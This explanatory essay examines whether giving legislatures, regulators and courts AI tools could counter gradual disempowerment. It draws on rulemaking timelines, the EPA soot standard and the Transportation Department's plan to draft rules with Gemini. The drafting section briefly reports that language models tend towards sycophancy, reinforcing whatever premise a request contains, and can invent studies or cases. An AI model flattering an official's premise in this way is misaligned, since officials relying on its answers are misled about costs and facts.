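# Using AI to speed up legislatures, regulators, courts and unions against gradual disempowerment by AI

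## Gradual disempowerment and the proposal to speed up institutions

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in the roles that made institutions depend on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, presented it as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which AI systems take control suddenly. In their account, companies, government departments and individuals each hand work to AI because it is better or cheaper. Over the years, without anyone having to seize control, people lose their say in an economy, a culture and a state that no longer depend on them.

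Some researchers who share this fear want public institutions to use AI themselves. With good tools, a legislature might draft laws faster, a regulator might watch more companies, and a union might bargain with an employer on more equal terms. Institutions that still answer to people could then act in time to make a difference. The main worry is that an institution that adopts AI to keep control may end up handing its decisions to the AI or to the company that supplies it.

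### Why states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and governments, for all their failures, mostly produce results that people want. They attribute this partly to explicit choices, such as voting, striking and buying, and partly to the implicit pressure that comes from institutions needing people's cooperation, which they suspect matters more. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and obey most laws without coercion. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to these needs, since states competing with their neighbours wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its police, and those people can refuse an order. This implicit pressure is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a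 society without it.

In some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, the government already lives mainly on outside income, typically from oil, instead of taxes. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the military. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to push other countries in the same direction. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits on that work, and a government would have less reason to develop its citizens' skills and keep their goodwill.

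AI could make a state even less dependent on its citizens than oil does. An oil state still employs human soldiers, judges and clerks, who may refuse a cruel order or apply a harsh rule leniently. AI could fill many of those posts. It could also help a government predict and suppress unrest, which would weaken protest as a last resort. If AI came to write and interpret the law, the law might become too complex for citizens to understand without AI.

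The comparison with oil states supports a claim about governments' incentives, which do not determine outcomes on their own. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so working institutions can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens. A defender of the thesis would answer that Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except a share of its revenue. Much depends on whether elections, courts and a free press could hold a government to account if it needed its citizens for neither money nor labour, which no historical case has tested. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms and analogies, and lists measuring human influence among the tasks still to do. One indicator it suggests is the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

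One reply to the thesis is that parts of society that still work well can correct failures in others. If workers lose their wages, for instance, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this form of burden shifting would make people depend more on the state while their influence over it was weakening. They also point out that the parts of society all influence one another. For example, a company that gains from replacing workers can spend part of the gain on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.

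### The speed gap

Gradual disempowerment would be less alarming if institutions could anticipate it and respond in time. The speed gap is the difference between how fast AI and its users change and how fast institutions can respond.

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving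 exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

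The trend is a less certain guide to the work of public institutions. Newsroom America describes two tests of judgement in METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Training is harder where success is vaguely defined, as in judging whether a regulation is fair, or takes a long time to appear. AI may therefore transform the industries a regulator oversees well before it becomes equally good at the regulator's job.

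The gap may also be widening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of the AI company Anthropic. The study found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

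Lawmaking is slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. While considering the proposal, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. These include large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. The final Act was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, seven years after it was proposed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

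Part of that time was added recently, when the EU delayed its main duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Duties for other high-risk systems start in August 2028. The obligation to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. If the four-month doubling in METR's original plot held for those 16 months, the leading models would be able to complete tasks 16 times as long by the end of them.

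That arithmetic shows how much can change during one legislative delay, but the delay was deliberate. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the European Parliament adopted the amendment in June 2026 amid talk of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo thinks that the Act regulates too much and that the amendment is largely cosmetic, a way for the EU to buy time. On that reading, the EU had its rules ready and chose to wait, so better drafting software would not have brought the date forward.

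### Bringing useful tools forward

Kulveit and colleagues list ways to strengthen human influence, the first of which is to develop "faster, more representative, and more robust democratic processes". They also want people to be able to understand AI systems or their outputs, and they suggest AI delegates, which would speak or bargain for a particular person or group. They offer these as directions for research and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They do not think more direct popular control would be enough, because a direct democracy might leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had already distorted.

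Their call is in some tension with another passage of the same paper, which describes a milder, "relative" disempowerment in which people stay prosperous and keep their elections but matter less. One sign it gives is politicians turning to AI to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A legislature that uses AI to work faster could look much the same from outside.

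In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a Forethought essay, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make a more developed case for building such tools. They single out tools that improve judgement, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems; tools that help parties coordinate, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification; and tools against specific dangers, such as systems that screen for pandemic pathogens.

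The argument depends on timing. Market demand will eventually produce most valuable tools, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. The gain may be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable tools, and many months or even years for a tool with few paying customers. When AI improves quickly, even a small gain can mean that a remedy arrives before the danger instead of after it. Suppose that AI makes a new kind of market manipulation easy in March, and that a regulator would have a tool to detect it in September. Bringing the tool forward by seven months would spare the regulator six months without a way to detect the manipulation, even if the technology two years later is the same either way.

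Several kinds of work could produce such a gain. Developers can collect specialised training data, write tests of how well a negotiation tool works, and build software that adapts a general model to a particular job. AI companies and governments can reserve computing power for the tools they consider most important. Sometimes the obstacle has little to do with AI, and it helps more to improve the interface or prepare an institution to use the tool as soon as it works. One group can do most of this alone, whereas delaying a harmful technology usually requires many groups to agree.

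The paper acknowledges that coordination tools can do harm. A small clique might use them to gain power and keep it. Tools that let a party bind itself to a course of action could encourage extortion by making threats more credible. They could also lock humanity into choices before it knows enough to choose well.

A different objection is that work on any AI tool may speed up AI as a whole, and so widen the gap that the tool was meant to close. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers by separating tools by how close they are to AI research. The success of a negotiation tool, which is far from AI research, might attract investment that speeds up AI progress, and might also slow it by drawing talented people away from work more central to that progress. The paper therefore predicts a very small net effect. A tool that automates research may well spill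 over into AI development, and in that case the paper treats the faster progress as a downside to weigh against the benefit of having the tool early.

This is a reasonable answer for small projects at the edge of the field, but a weaker one for the adoption of AI across a whole government, because a government is a very large customer. The paper also concedes in its appendices that the effort may be wasted, because the market may have supplied the tool anyway or newer models may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The paper therefore favours neglected areas and durable assets such as good datasets.

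### The case for early adoption by government

AI tools help only if institutions adopt them. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) gives three reasons for the US federal government to start adopting them early.

The most direct reason for governments to adopt AI is that it may create technically difficult problems in quick succession, which ordinary government competence may not be enough to handle. Vaintrob imagines a Securities and Exchange Commission that scans markets for early signs of manipulation, and an export-control office that checks compliance automatically. Legislatures might use platforms that gather the views of many interested parties, suggest compromises and test drafts against existing statutes. Agencies cannot start using such systems in the middle of an emergency, because they must first buy them, train staff and rebuild the older systems that the new ones connect to.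 Vaintrob adds that AI will not solve the problems of poor judgement, polarisation or selfish leaders in government.

Democratic oversight also has to keep up with the groups it oversees. A company that uses AI well may earn large profits and turn them into political influence, including through AI-assisted lobbying. Companies that sell AI to the state also gain leverage, especially over agencies that lack the expertise to judge the product. Power may also shift within government without anyone planning it. An office that adopts AI early can handle more work, takes on more responsibility and outgrows other offices. A legislature that lags behind the executive in adopting AI would likewise slowly lose its ability to supervise it.

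Vaintrob's remaining reason is that a government which holds back now may rush later. After a conspicuous failure or a change in political priorities, agencies might skimp on testing and security to adopt AI quickly. By then fewer companies might dominate the market, which would weaken the government's bargaining position, and the systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy badly. Gradual adoption gives agencies time to build expertise and learn from small mistakes. This argument should matter even to someone who doubts that AI improves government, because it assumes only that adoption will come sooner or later. But it requires early adoption to be careful. Vaintrob admits that steady use might instead make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want to automate more than they can safely manage.

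Vaintrob acknowledges other dangers. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to subvert democratic processes or to reach sensitive data. Reliance on AI could weaken the oversight of AI companies that adoption was supposed to strengthen. Agencies might trade reliability for efficiency where they should not, and automated military systems might escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and hurry their own. Vaintrob also expects government demand to raise investment in AI, which could leave society less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. This revives the objection about speeding up AI, and the effect is hard to dismiss as marginal when the buyer is as large as the US government.

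Vaintrob rejects a simple choice between faster and slower adoption because no single lever controls how fast the federal government adopts AI. Vaintrob instead favors measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, putting government data in order and writing clear rules that distinguish risky uses from harmless ones. In case adoption fails anyway, the essay recommends independent auditors who could stand in for a weak government, and standby teams of experts for a government that suddenly rushes to adopt AI.

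### How far adoption has gone

In April 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob, writing that month, expected the gap in AI use between government and business to grow.

Federal agencies' reported uses of AI have since risen from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the exact 2025 total as 3,611. GovExec reports growth of 105% from 2024 to 2025, based on 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130.

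Both percentages overstate the change in what agencies do. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out. The total also includes projects that agencies have not yet launched, and about 9% of it is projects they have retired. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the projects whose stage agencies reported were pilots or had not reached deployment. Five large agencies account for more than half of all uses, while the 11 small agencies that reported have 60 in total.

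The total is too low in other respects. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the heaviest user in Vaintrob's figures. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also lets agencies report common commercial products in a separate, consolidated form, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Everyday use of chatbots is therefore barely counted in the 3,611, although it may be the largest change. FedScoop quotes an OMB official as saying that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a chatbot.

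These numbers suggest that the government is not standing still, but they do not show that it has caught up with companies, which have also been adopting AI. The government's expertise has not kept pace with its use of AI either. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time posts requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Some of the required information about risk controls is also missing for more than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies class as "high-impact". Agencies may have safeguards that they failed to record, but outsiders cannot tell.

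### Assistance and delegation

A count of AI uses also shows little about who decides, since one agency may use software to prepare a decision while another uses the same software to make it. The use of AI is assistance if officials still understand and check its output and can reject it, and delegation if the output settles the matter in practice, regardless of who signs the decision.

The US government has tried to draw a similar line and has found it hard to apply. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The 2025 rule covers only AI that serves as "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them because agencies said they were not the principal basis for a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the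 immigration enforcement agency declared systems not high-impact for that reason, while the border agency kept the label for systems whose output was also not the sole basis for action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

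One of the relabelled uses sorts threats for FBI field offices. An agent formally decides what to pursue, but if agents have time to read only the top of a ranked list, the ranking determines what happens to every report further down. Whether the tool assists or decides then depends on the agents' workload as much as on the software, and no inventory records that workload.

Using AI to speed up institutions might worsen disempowerment. When tools produce drafts, alerts and rankings faster than officials can check them, officials end up delegating decisions to AI without anyone having chosen this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have stayed responsive because they needed people's cooperation. Each official whose judgement the state stops needing is one fewer person whose cooperation it depends on.

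## Which delays AI can shorten

The case for giving institutions AI rests largely on the time it would save, which depends on how they spend their time now. A law or regulation usually begins when someone notices a problem. Officials gather evidence and write a draft, the public comments on it, and those with a say bargain over the text. Lawyers and senior officials review the result, opponents may challenge it in court, and enforcement can take years more. Large language models read and write quickly, so they can help wherever officials are reading and writing, but they help much less where officials are waiting for a court or arguing about what they want.

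### How long regulations take

The most detailed measurements are of US federal regulations. Most of these go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 16 regulations it reviewed took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

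The consumer group Public Citizen studied a larger set of rules. It found that an economically significant rule took about 2.5 years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Some agencies add a round of consultation before they have a proposal. Economically significant rules with that extra round took 4.4 years on average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, and 4.7 years if the agency also made a full study of the effects on small businesses. Legal Planet cautions that the extra round may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

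The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the problem is exaggerated. Its paper *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication, with 46.3% of rules taking less than a year and about 11% taking more than five. Even on these figures, the EPA's air office typically takes 2.5 years for a significant rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from when each group starts counting. Public Citizen includes the months or years an agency spends collecting evidence and writing its proposal, whereas Cato starts when the proposal appears. The samples also differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be unreliable. Together, though, the figures suggest that a good part of the time passes before the public has anything to comment on.

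### The fine-particle air standard

In 2024 the EPA lowered its limit on the annual average level of fine particles, or soot, in outdoor air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses this as an example of what is wrong with American rulemaking. The EPA took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. The preamble explaining the change ran to 200 pages, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. The example is slightly unfair, because the proposal, EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2023), also covered the public air quality index and pollution monitoring. It is still a good case to examine stage by stage, because the dates of most stages are public.

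| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and drafting | June 2021 to 27 January 2023 | about 19 months |
| Public comment | 27 January to 28 March 2023 | 2 months |
| Answering comments and deciding | 28 March 2023 to 6 March 2024 | about 11 months |
| Challenge in the appeals court | March 2024 to 26 June 2026 | about 27 months |

The evidence stage had a scientific part and a political part. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the EPA decided in December 2020 to keep the limit at 12, after its scientific advisers failed to agree. Under a new president, it reopened the question, updated its review of the research and consulted the advisers again. This time they all thought 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would do. AI could have found and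 summarised the new studies faster, but it could not have settled how much risk to accept. The Clean Air Act leaves that to the judgement of the EPA's head, who must allow "an adequate margin of safety".

The comments show a similar mixture. Besides the preamble, the agency wrote a separate 158-page reply, EPA's *Responses to Significant Comments on the 2023 Proposed Rule* (2024). Some commenters attacked the agency's method for deciding whether a pollutant causes a disease. The EPA defended it point by point, citing a panel of 12 outside experts who had found the method's basic structure sound. Software can sort 700,000 comments and pick out those that raise this objection, but whether the objection is right is a scientific question, and the agency has to be able to defend its answer in court.

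The court stage took almost as long as all of the agency's work, and little of it was paperwork. The judges heard the case in December 2024. Two months later the EPA, now under a different president, asked them to put it on hold, and it stayed on hold until they ruled. The agency first said it would write a replacement rule, but in November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the standard it had originally defended. The court refused and unanimously upheld the limit (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The lawsuits over the 2020 decision have been on hold for more than five years.

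After the ruling, industry groups asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The EPA also still had to designate which areas met the new limit, which applies by 2032 according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

One part of the ruling may save more time than software would. The judges decided that the EPA can revise a standard between the reviews the law requires every five years without first completing a "thorough review" of the science, which the challengers had argued was necessary. Vargas notes that the agency can therefore move sooner when new research appears.

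### What a faster stage saves

Public Citizen points out that agencies could use AI at nearly every step, from finding subjects for new rules to answering comments. The saving depends on how much of the calendar those steps take up. Suppose that a process lasts T months, that AI speeds up a share p of that time, and that this share becomes s times as fast. Then:

new time = T(1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they improve only part of it.

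Suppose a hypothetical regulation takes 36 months, and 9 of those go to work that AI can make ten times faster, so p is 0.25 and s is 10. The 9 months shrink to 0.9, the other 27 stay the same, and the regulation takes 27.9 months. A tool that did the same work instantly would save only another 0.9 months. Increasing the share of the process that AI speeds up helps far more than improving the tool. If AI doubled the speed of three quarters of the process, the regulation would take 22.5 months.

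The share p refers to elapsed time, which can differ greatly from staff time. If lawyers draft a rule while everyone waits for the scientific advisers to report, faster drafting frees the lawyers for other work, but the rule is not finished any sooner.

The formula gives a rough upper limit on the time AI could have saved on the air standard. The process took 60 months, from the announcement in June 2021 to the ruling in June 2026. If the work in the 11 months after the comment period had gone ten times faster, the process would have taken about 50 months. If the evidence stage had also gone ten times faster, it would have taken about 33. But the 33-month figure assumes that the advisers could have reviewed the science, and the EPA's head could have chosen a number, in a tenth of the time.

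In their November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time saved would reduce the number of doublings while the hypothetical regulation was being prepared from about 10 to about 8. By the time it was ready, the leading models could complete tasks about 200 times as long as when work on it began, instead of about 1,000 times. The regulator would be less far behind, but it would still be writing rules for models that had long since been replaced.

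Doublings of task length are only a rough measure of the need for new rules. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can finish a 20-hour programming job instead of a 10-hour one may raise no new question for a banking regulator. A small improvement in another skill, such as imitating voices, might make a type of fraud cheap enough to need an immediate response. The need for rules also depends on prices, adoption and existing law. Some rules remain useful through many doublings because they do not depend on what a model can do. The EU's requirement that people be told when they are dealing with an AI applies equally to weak and strong chatbots.

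### Review capacity

The formula also leaves out the work that AI creates, above all checking its output. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) compares language models to junior employees, who can be diligent and well informed but whose work a manager still has to review. An agency should therefore use AI only as fast as its staff can check the output. Ascher calls human capacity for oversight a "rate-limiting factor".

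In another invented example, a regulator has 15 reviewers who together work 2,400 hours a month. A proper review of one rule takes 300 hours, so they can properly review 8 rules a month. With AI, the drafting staff now produce 40. Reviewing all 40 properly would take 75 reviewers. If the regulator signs all 40 with its current staff, each rule gets 60 hours of review, a fifth of what it needs. A monthly target for finished rules would be enough to cause this, even if nobody decided to review less carefully.

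AI can also help with the checking. If it verified every citation and cut the review to 200 hours, the same staff could handle 12 rules. Ascher advises agencies not to use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the original task. An agency lawyer can readily confirm that a model has applied one court case correctly, but confirming that a rule agrees with every relevant precedent would mean repeating the research. Ascher has doubts about using models on large collections of comments for the same reason. Agencies might address this by trying the tool on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the ones staff wrote at the time.

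Ascher, a lawyer, was assessing the models available in April 2026 and expected parts of the assessment to become outdated. As models make fewer mistakes, an agency can reasonably rely more on spot checks. But reading a rule closely also gives an official the knowledge to explain it, defend it or refuse to sign it, and an official who hasn't read it lacks that knowledge however few mistakes the model makes. Ascher is therefore very sceptical of plans to automate most of a rulemaking, such as the US Transportation Department's reported plan to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules.

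An institution can also become faster and still fall behind, because the people who deal with it have AI too. Suppose an office receives 1,000 filings a month and can handle 1,000. AI raises its capacity to 1,200, but it also makes filings easier to write, and 1,300 now arrive. The backlog grows by 100 a month, so after a year 1,200 filings are waiting, which is a month's work. Mass comments written with AI could put a regulator in this position, and more people representing themselves could do the same to a court.

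### Disagreement and incentives

Time spent on purely clerical work is the easiest to save. In Government Executive (2026), Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how agencies' contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them out and sort them into categories by hand. Software now does this work quickly.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi expect language models to be very good at writing routine official prose and at translating between the jargons of different government offices. The US armed services use terms so differently that the Pentagon runs a programme to agree on definitions. Models could also combine information that a large organisation holds without knowing it, such as paper files in one field office and statistics in another. Farrell and Shalizi warn that two offices may use different words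 because they do different things, and that a smooth translation could hide the difference until it causes trouble.

They do not expect AI to remove the need to choose between goals that cannot be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency, had to weigh reviving the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. Someone must tell an optimising program how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other, which is what officials are arguing about. Such choices also arise at every level of an agency, because staff keep revising both means and ends as they learn what a policy does in practice.

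Disagreement takes time partly because the people who disagree have to be persuaded to accept the outcome. AI can shorten the part of the delay that comes from misunderstanding, for example by showing each side what it would give up in a compromise. A capable enough model could also propose a balance, perhaps a better one than a tired committee would reach, and the proposal might be useful. But the losing side would have no more reason to accept that balance because a model proposed it, and if officials adopted it to end the argument, the model would have made the political decision.

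Other delays and failures come from officials' incentives. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel argues that better tools raise an agency's output without changing its aims. He believes that agencies mostly make their decisions before the public process begins. If so, AI would let them write more impressive justifications for those decisions, and courts and the public would see "scrutability theater" instead of the real reasons. Scrutability is how easily courts, legislators and the public can understand an official decision and see who is responsible for it. Broughel wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for results.

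Some of Broughel's own evidence suggests that the comment process is more than theatre. In a GAO survey that the essay cites, nearly all of the 52 programme offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their final rules, although offices have an obvious reason to describe themselves as open to persuasion. Caputo, replying to Broughel in the same magazine, accepts that agencies need the right incentives and suggests that AI might supply them if Congress, courts and the public used it to examine agency decisions. Officials have more reason to write an honest 200-page preamble if they expect outsiders to test every assumption in it.

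In the air case, incentives caused the longest single pause. The EPA had competent lawyers and a complete record, but its new leadership no longer wanted the rule. Faster software would have helped the agency file its motions for delay. Incentives also slow the adoption of AI. One obstacle Vaintrob lists is that agencies and their staff are very reluctant to take risks.

### Delay on purpose

Lawmakers created some delays on purpose. Rules with large economic effects must wait 60 days before taking effect so that Congress has time to examine them, and a general drive to save time might abolish that wait. GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services sometimes counted the 60 days from when a rule went on display for public inspection, not from its official publication. The department explained that its rules were long and complex and could take weeks to process for publication.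 Congress therefore had less time to examine them, and faster processing would have protected the waiting period.

GAO notes in a later report that agencies can also skip the usual comment period before issuing a rule if they find good cause, such as an emergency, so the law already allows some faster action when delay would be harmful.

Hurried rules can also cause delays later. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government builds up "regulatory debt" when it stretches laws written for other industries to cover new technology, and that its race to regulate the most advanced AI is adding to it. They borrow the term from programmers' "technical debt", meaning shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. They want Congress to rebuild the foundations of regulation and create a new expert agency, which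 would be slower at first.

The political theorist William Scheuerman makes a more general case for slowness in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He argues that the separation of powers assumes a legislature that deliberates slowly and makes general laws for the future, and an executive that reacts quickly to events. As society speeds up, slow lawmaking looks inadequate and legislatures hand more power to the executive. AI could add to this shift, as Vaintrob fears, if agencies adopted it sooner than legislatures did.

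The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (published in English in 2013), describes politics falling behind the pace of the economy. Democratic decisions take time because people have to organise, form opinions and find common ground, and they take longer as societies become more diverse. Rosa also notes that time-saving technology often leaves people busier. An email takes less time to write than a letter, but people now write many more emails than they ever wrote letters. Similarly, a regulator that could draft a rule in a week might be expected to issue fifty a year.

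Whether speed is welcome also depends on whom it serves. Farrell draws this distinction in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), an essay on the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led for the Trump administration. DOGE treated officials mainly as an obstacle to carrying out leaders' orders, while other reformers want to free them from red tape so that they can respond to the public. Both would call the result a faster government, but DOGE's version saves time partly by removing steps at which an official might have objected.

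Still, some delays add no deliberation. The soot lawsuits sat on hold for five years without giving anyone a chance to deliberate, and sorting comments by hand did not help agencies make better decisions. According to *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the usual argument for AI in rulemaking is that automating menial tasks would leave officials more time for the substance of a rule. AI saved 8.1 months on the invented regulation, so the regulator could spend three months on hearings with the people the rule affects and still finish more than five months early.

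The blog post's objection is that using AI to complete the required procedures may defeat their purpose. An agency is supposed to consider what people tell it, and having a model answer each comment does not by itself achieve that. The reply holds only if officials spend the saved time on the substance, and an agency that has lost much of its staff may need all of that time just to keep up. Ascher observes that the Trump administration is cutting the federal workforce while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals, and is turning to AI to get more done with fewer people.

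## Drafting laws and regulations

An understaffed agency can see the benefit of AI most easily in drafting, because a language model produces in minutes a document that looks like weeks of work. But the document also has to change the law as its sponsors intended, fit with existing law and survive a challenge in court. A drafting tool takes several steps to produce such a text, and it can fail at each of them.

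### From instruction to signature

Suppose a regulator wants gas pipeline operators to inspect their valves every year instead of every three years, and an official tells a language model what the rule should do. If the instruction leaves out which pipelines the rule covers, or what happens to an operator that misses a deadline, the model will probably fill the gap with something plausible, and the official may never notice there was a choice to make. The wording of the instruction also matters. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, warns that language models tend towards sycophancy, meaning they reinforce whatever premise a request contains. An official who asks why yearly inspections are worth their cost will probably get a list of reasons, even if the inspections would be a waste of money.

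The tool then retrieves the existing law, usually by searching a database of statutes, regulations and court decisions and passing the relevant passages to the model. This reduces the model's reliance on its training data, which may be out of date. But the search can miss a definition three chapters away, so that the draft uses the word "operator" in the wrong sense. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a large rulemaking, such as the EPA's 700,000 comments on soot, is far longer.

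The model then drafts the regulation. A US regulation has a binding part, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations and may be only a line long, and a much longer preamble that explains the amendment. Language models are better suited to the preamble because it is ordinary explanatory prose, but it is also where they are most likely to hallucinate, such as by inventing a study or a court case. Errors in the binding part are rarer because it is shorter, but they do more damage. If the draft says "valves" where the regulator meant "emergency valves", operators may have to inspect many times more valves than intended.

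Ordinary software can easily confirm that a cited section exists and that cross-references lead to the right place. It is harder to confirm that a real court case supports the sentence that cites it, or that the new rule doesn't clash with another agency's. A second model can look for such problems, but it may also misread the law. An employee of the Department of Housing and Urban Development told the Washington Post that an AI tool had wrongly flagged regulations for going beyond the statute. The tool had "read the language wrong", according to a passage quoted in Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

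Finally, officials edit the draft and someone signs it. How many problems they catch depends on the agency's review capacity. Editing a finished draft also directs their attention to the sentences on the page. An official correcting a fluent draft of the valve rule might not ask whether two years was a better interval than one, a question they would have considered if they had written the rule from scratch.

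### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. Based on internal records and interviews with six employees, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write such rules with its own version of Google's Gemini.

More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, though it appeared to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Attendees said the presenter called most preamble text "word salad" and was not much worried about hallucinations, since staff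 would catch them. One employee concluded that the staff's future job would be to proofread.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to take a rule from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review, because getting a draft out of Gemini "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes". According to the meeting notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good.

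The 20 minutes cover only generating the text, so everything else, including the evidence and the legal analysis, has to fit in the 30 days. The EPA spent about 19 months on that stage of its soot standard. If Gemini had done 80 to 90% of that work instantly, and the rest had taken as long as before, the stage would still have lasted two to four months. Many transportation rules are much simpler than an air quality standard, and some could no doubt be ready in a month. To meet the target for a complex rule, staff would have to rush the work that the presenter had left to them.

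The department also has fewer people to do this work. It had 57,000 employees when Trump returned to office and has since lost nearly 4,000 on net, including more than 100 attorneys. Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Current models know far more law than an intern does, so the comparison is unfair, but Horton's worry about mistakes in safety rules doesn't depend on it. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and one thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

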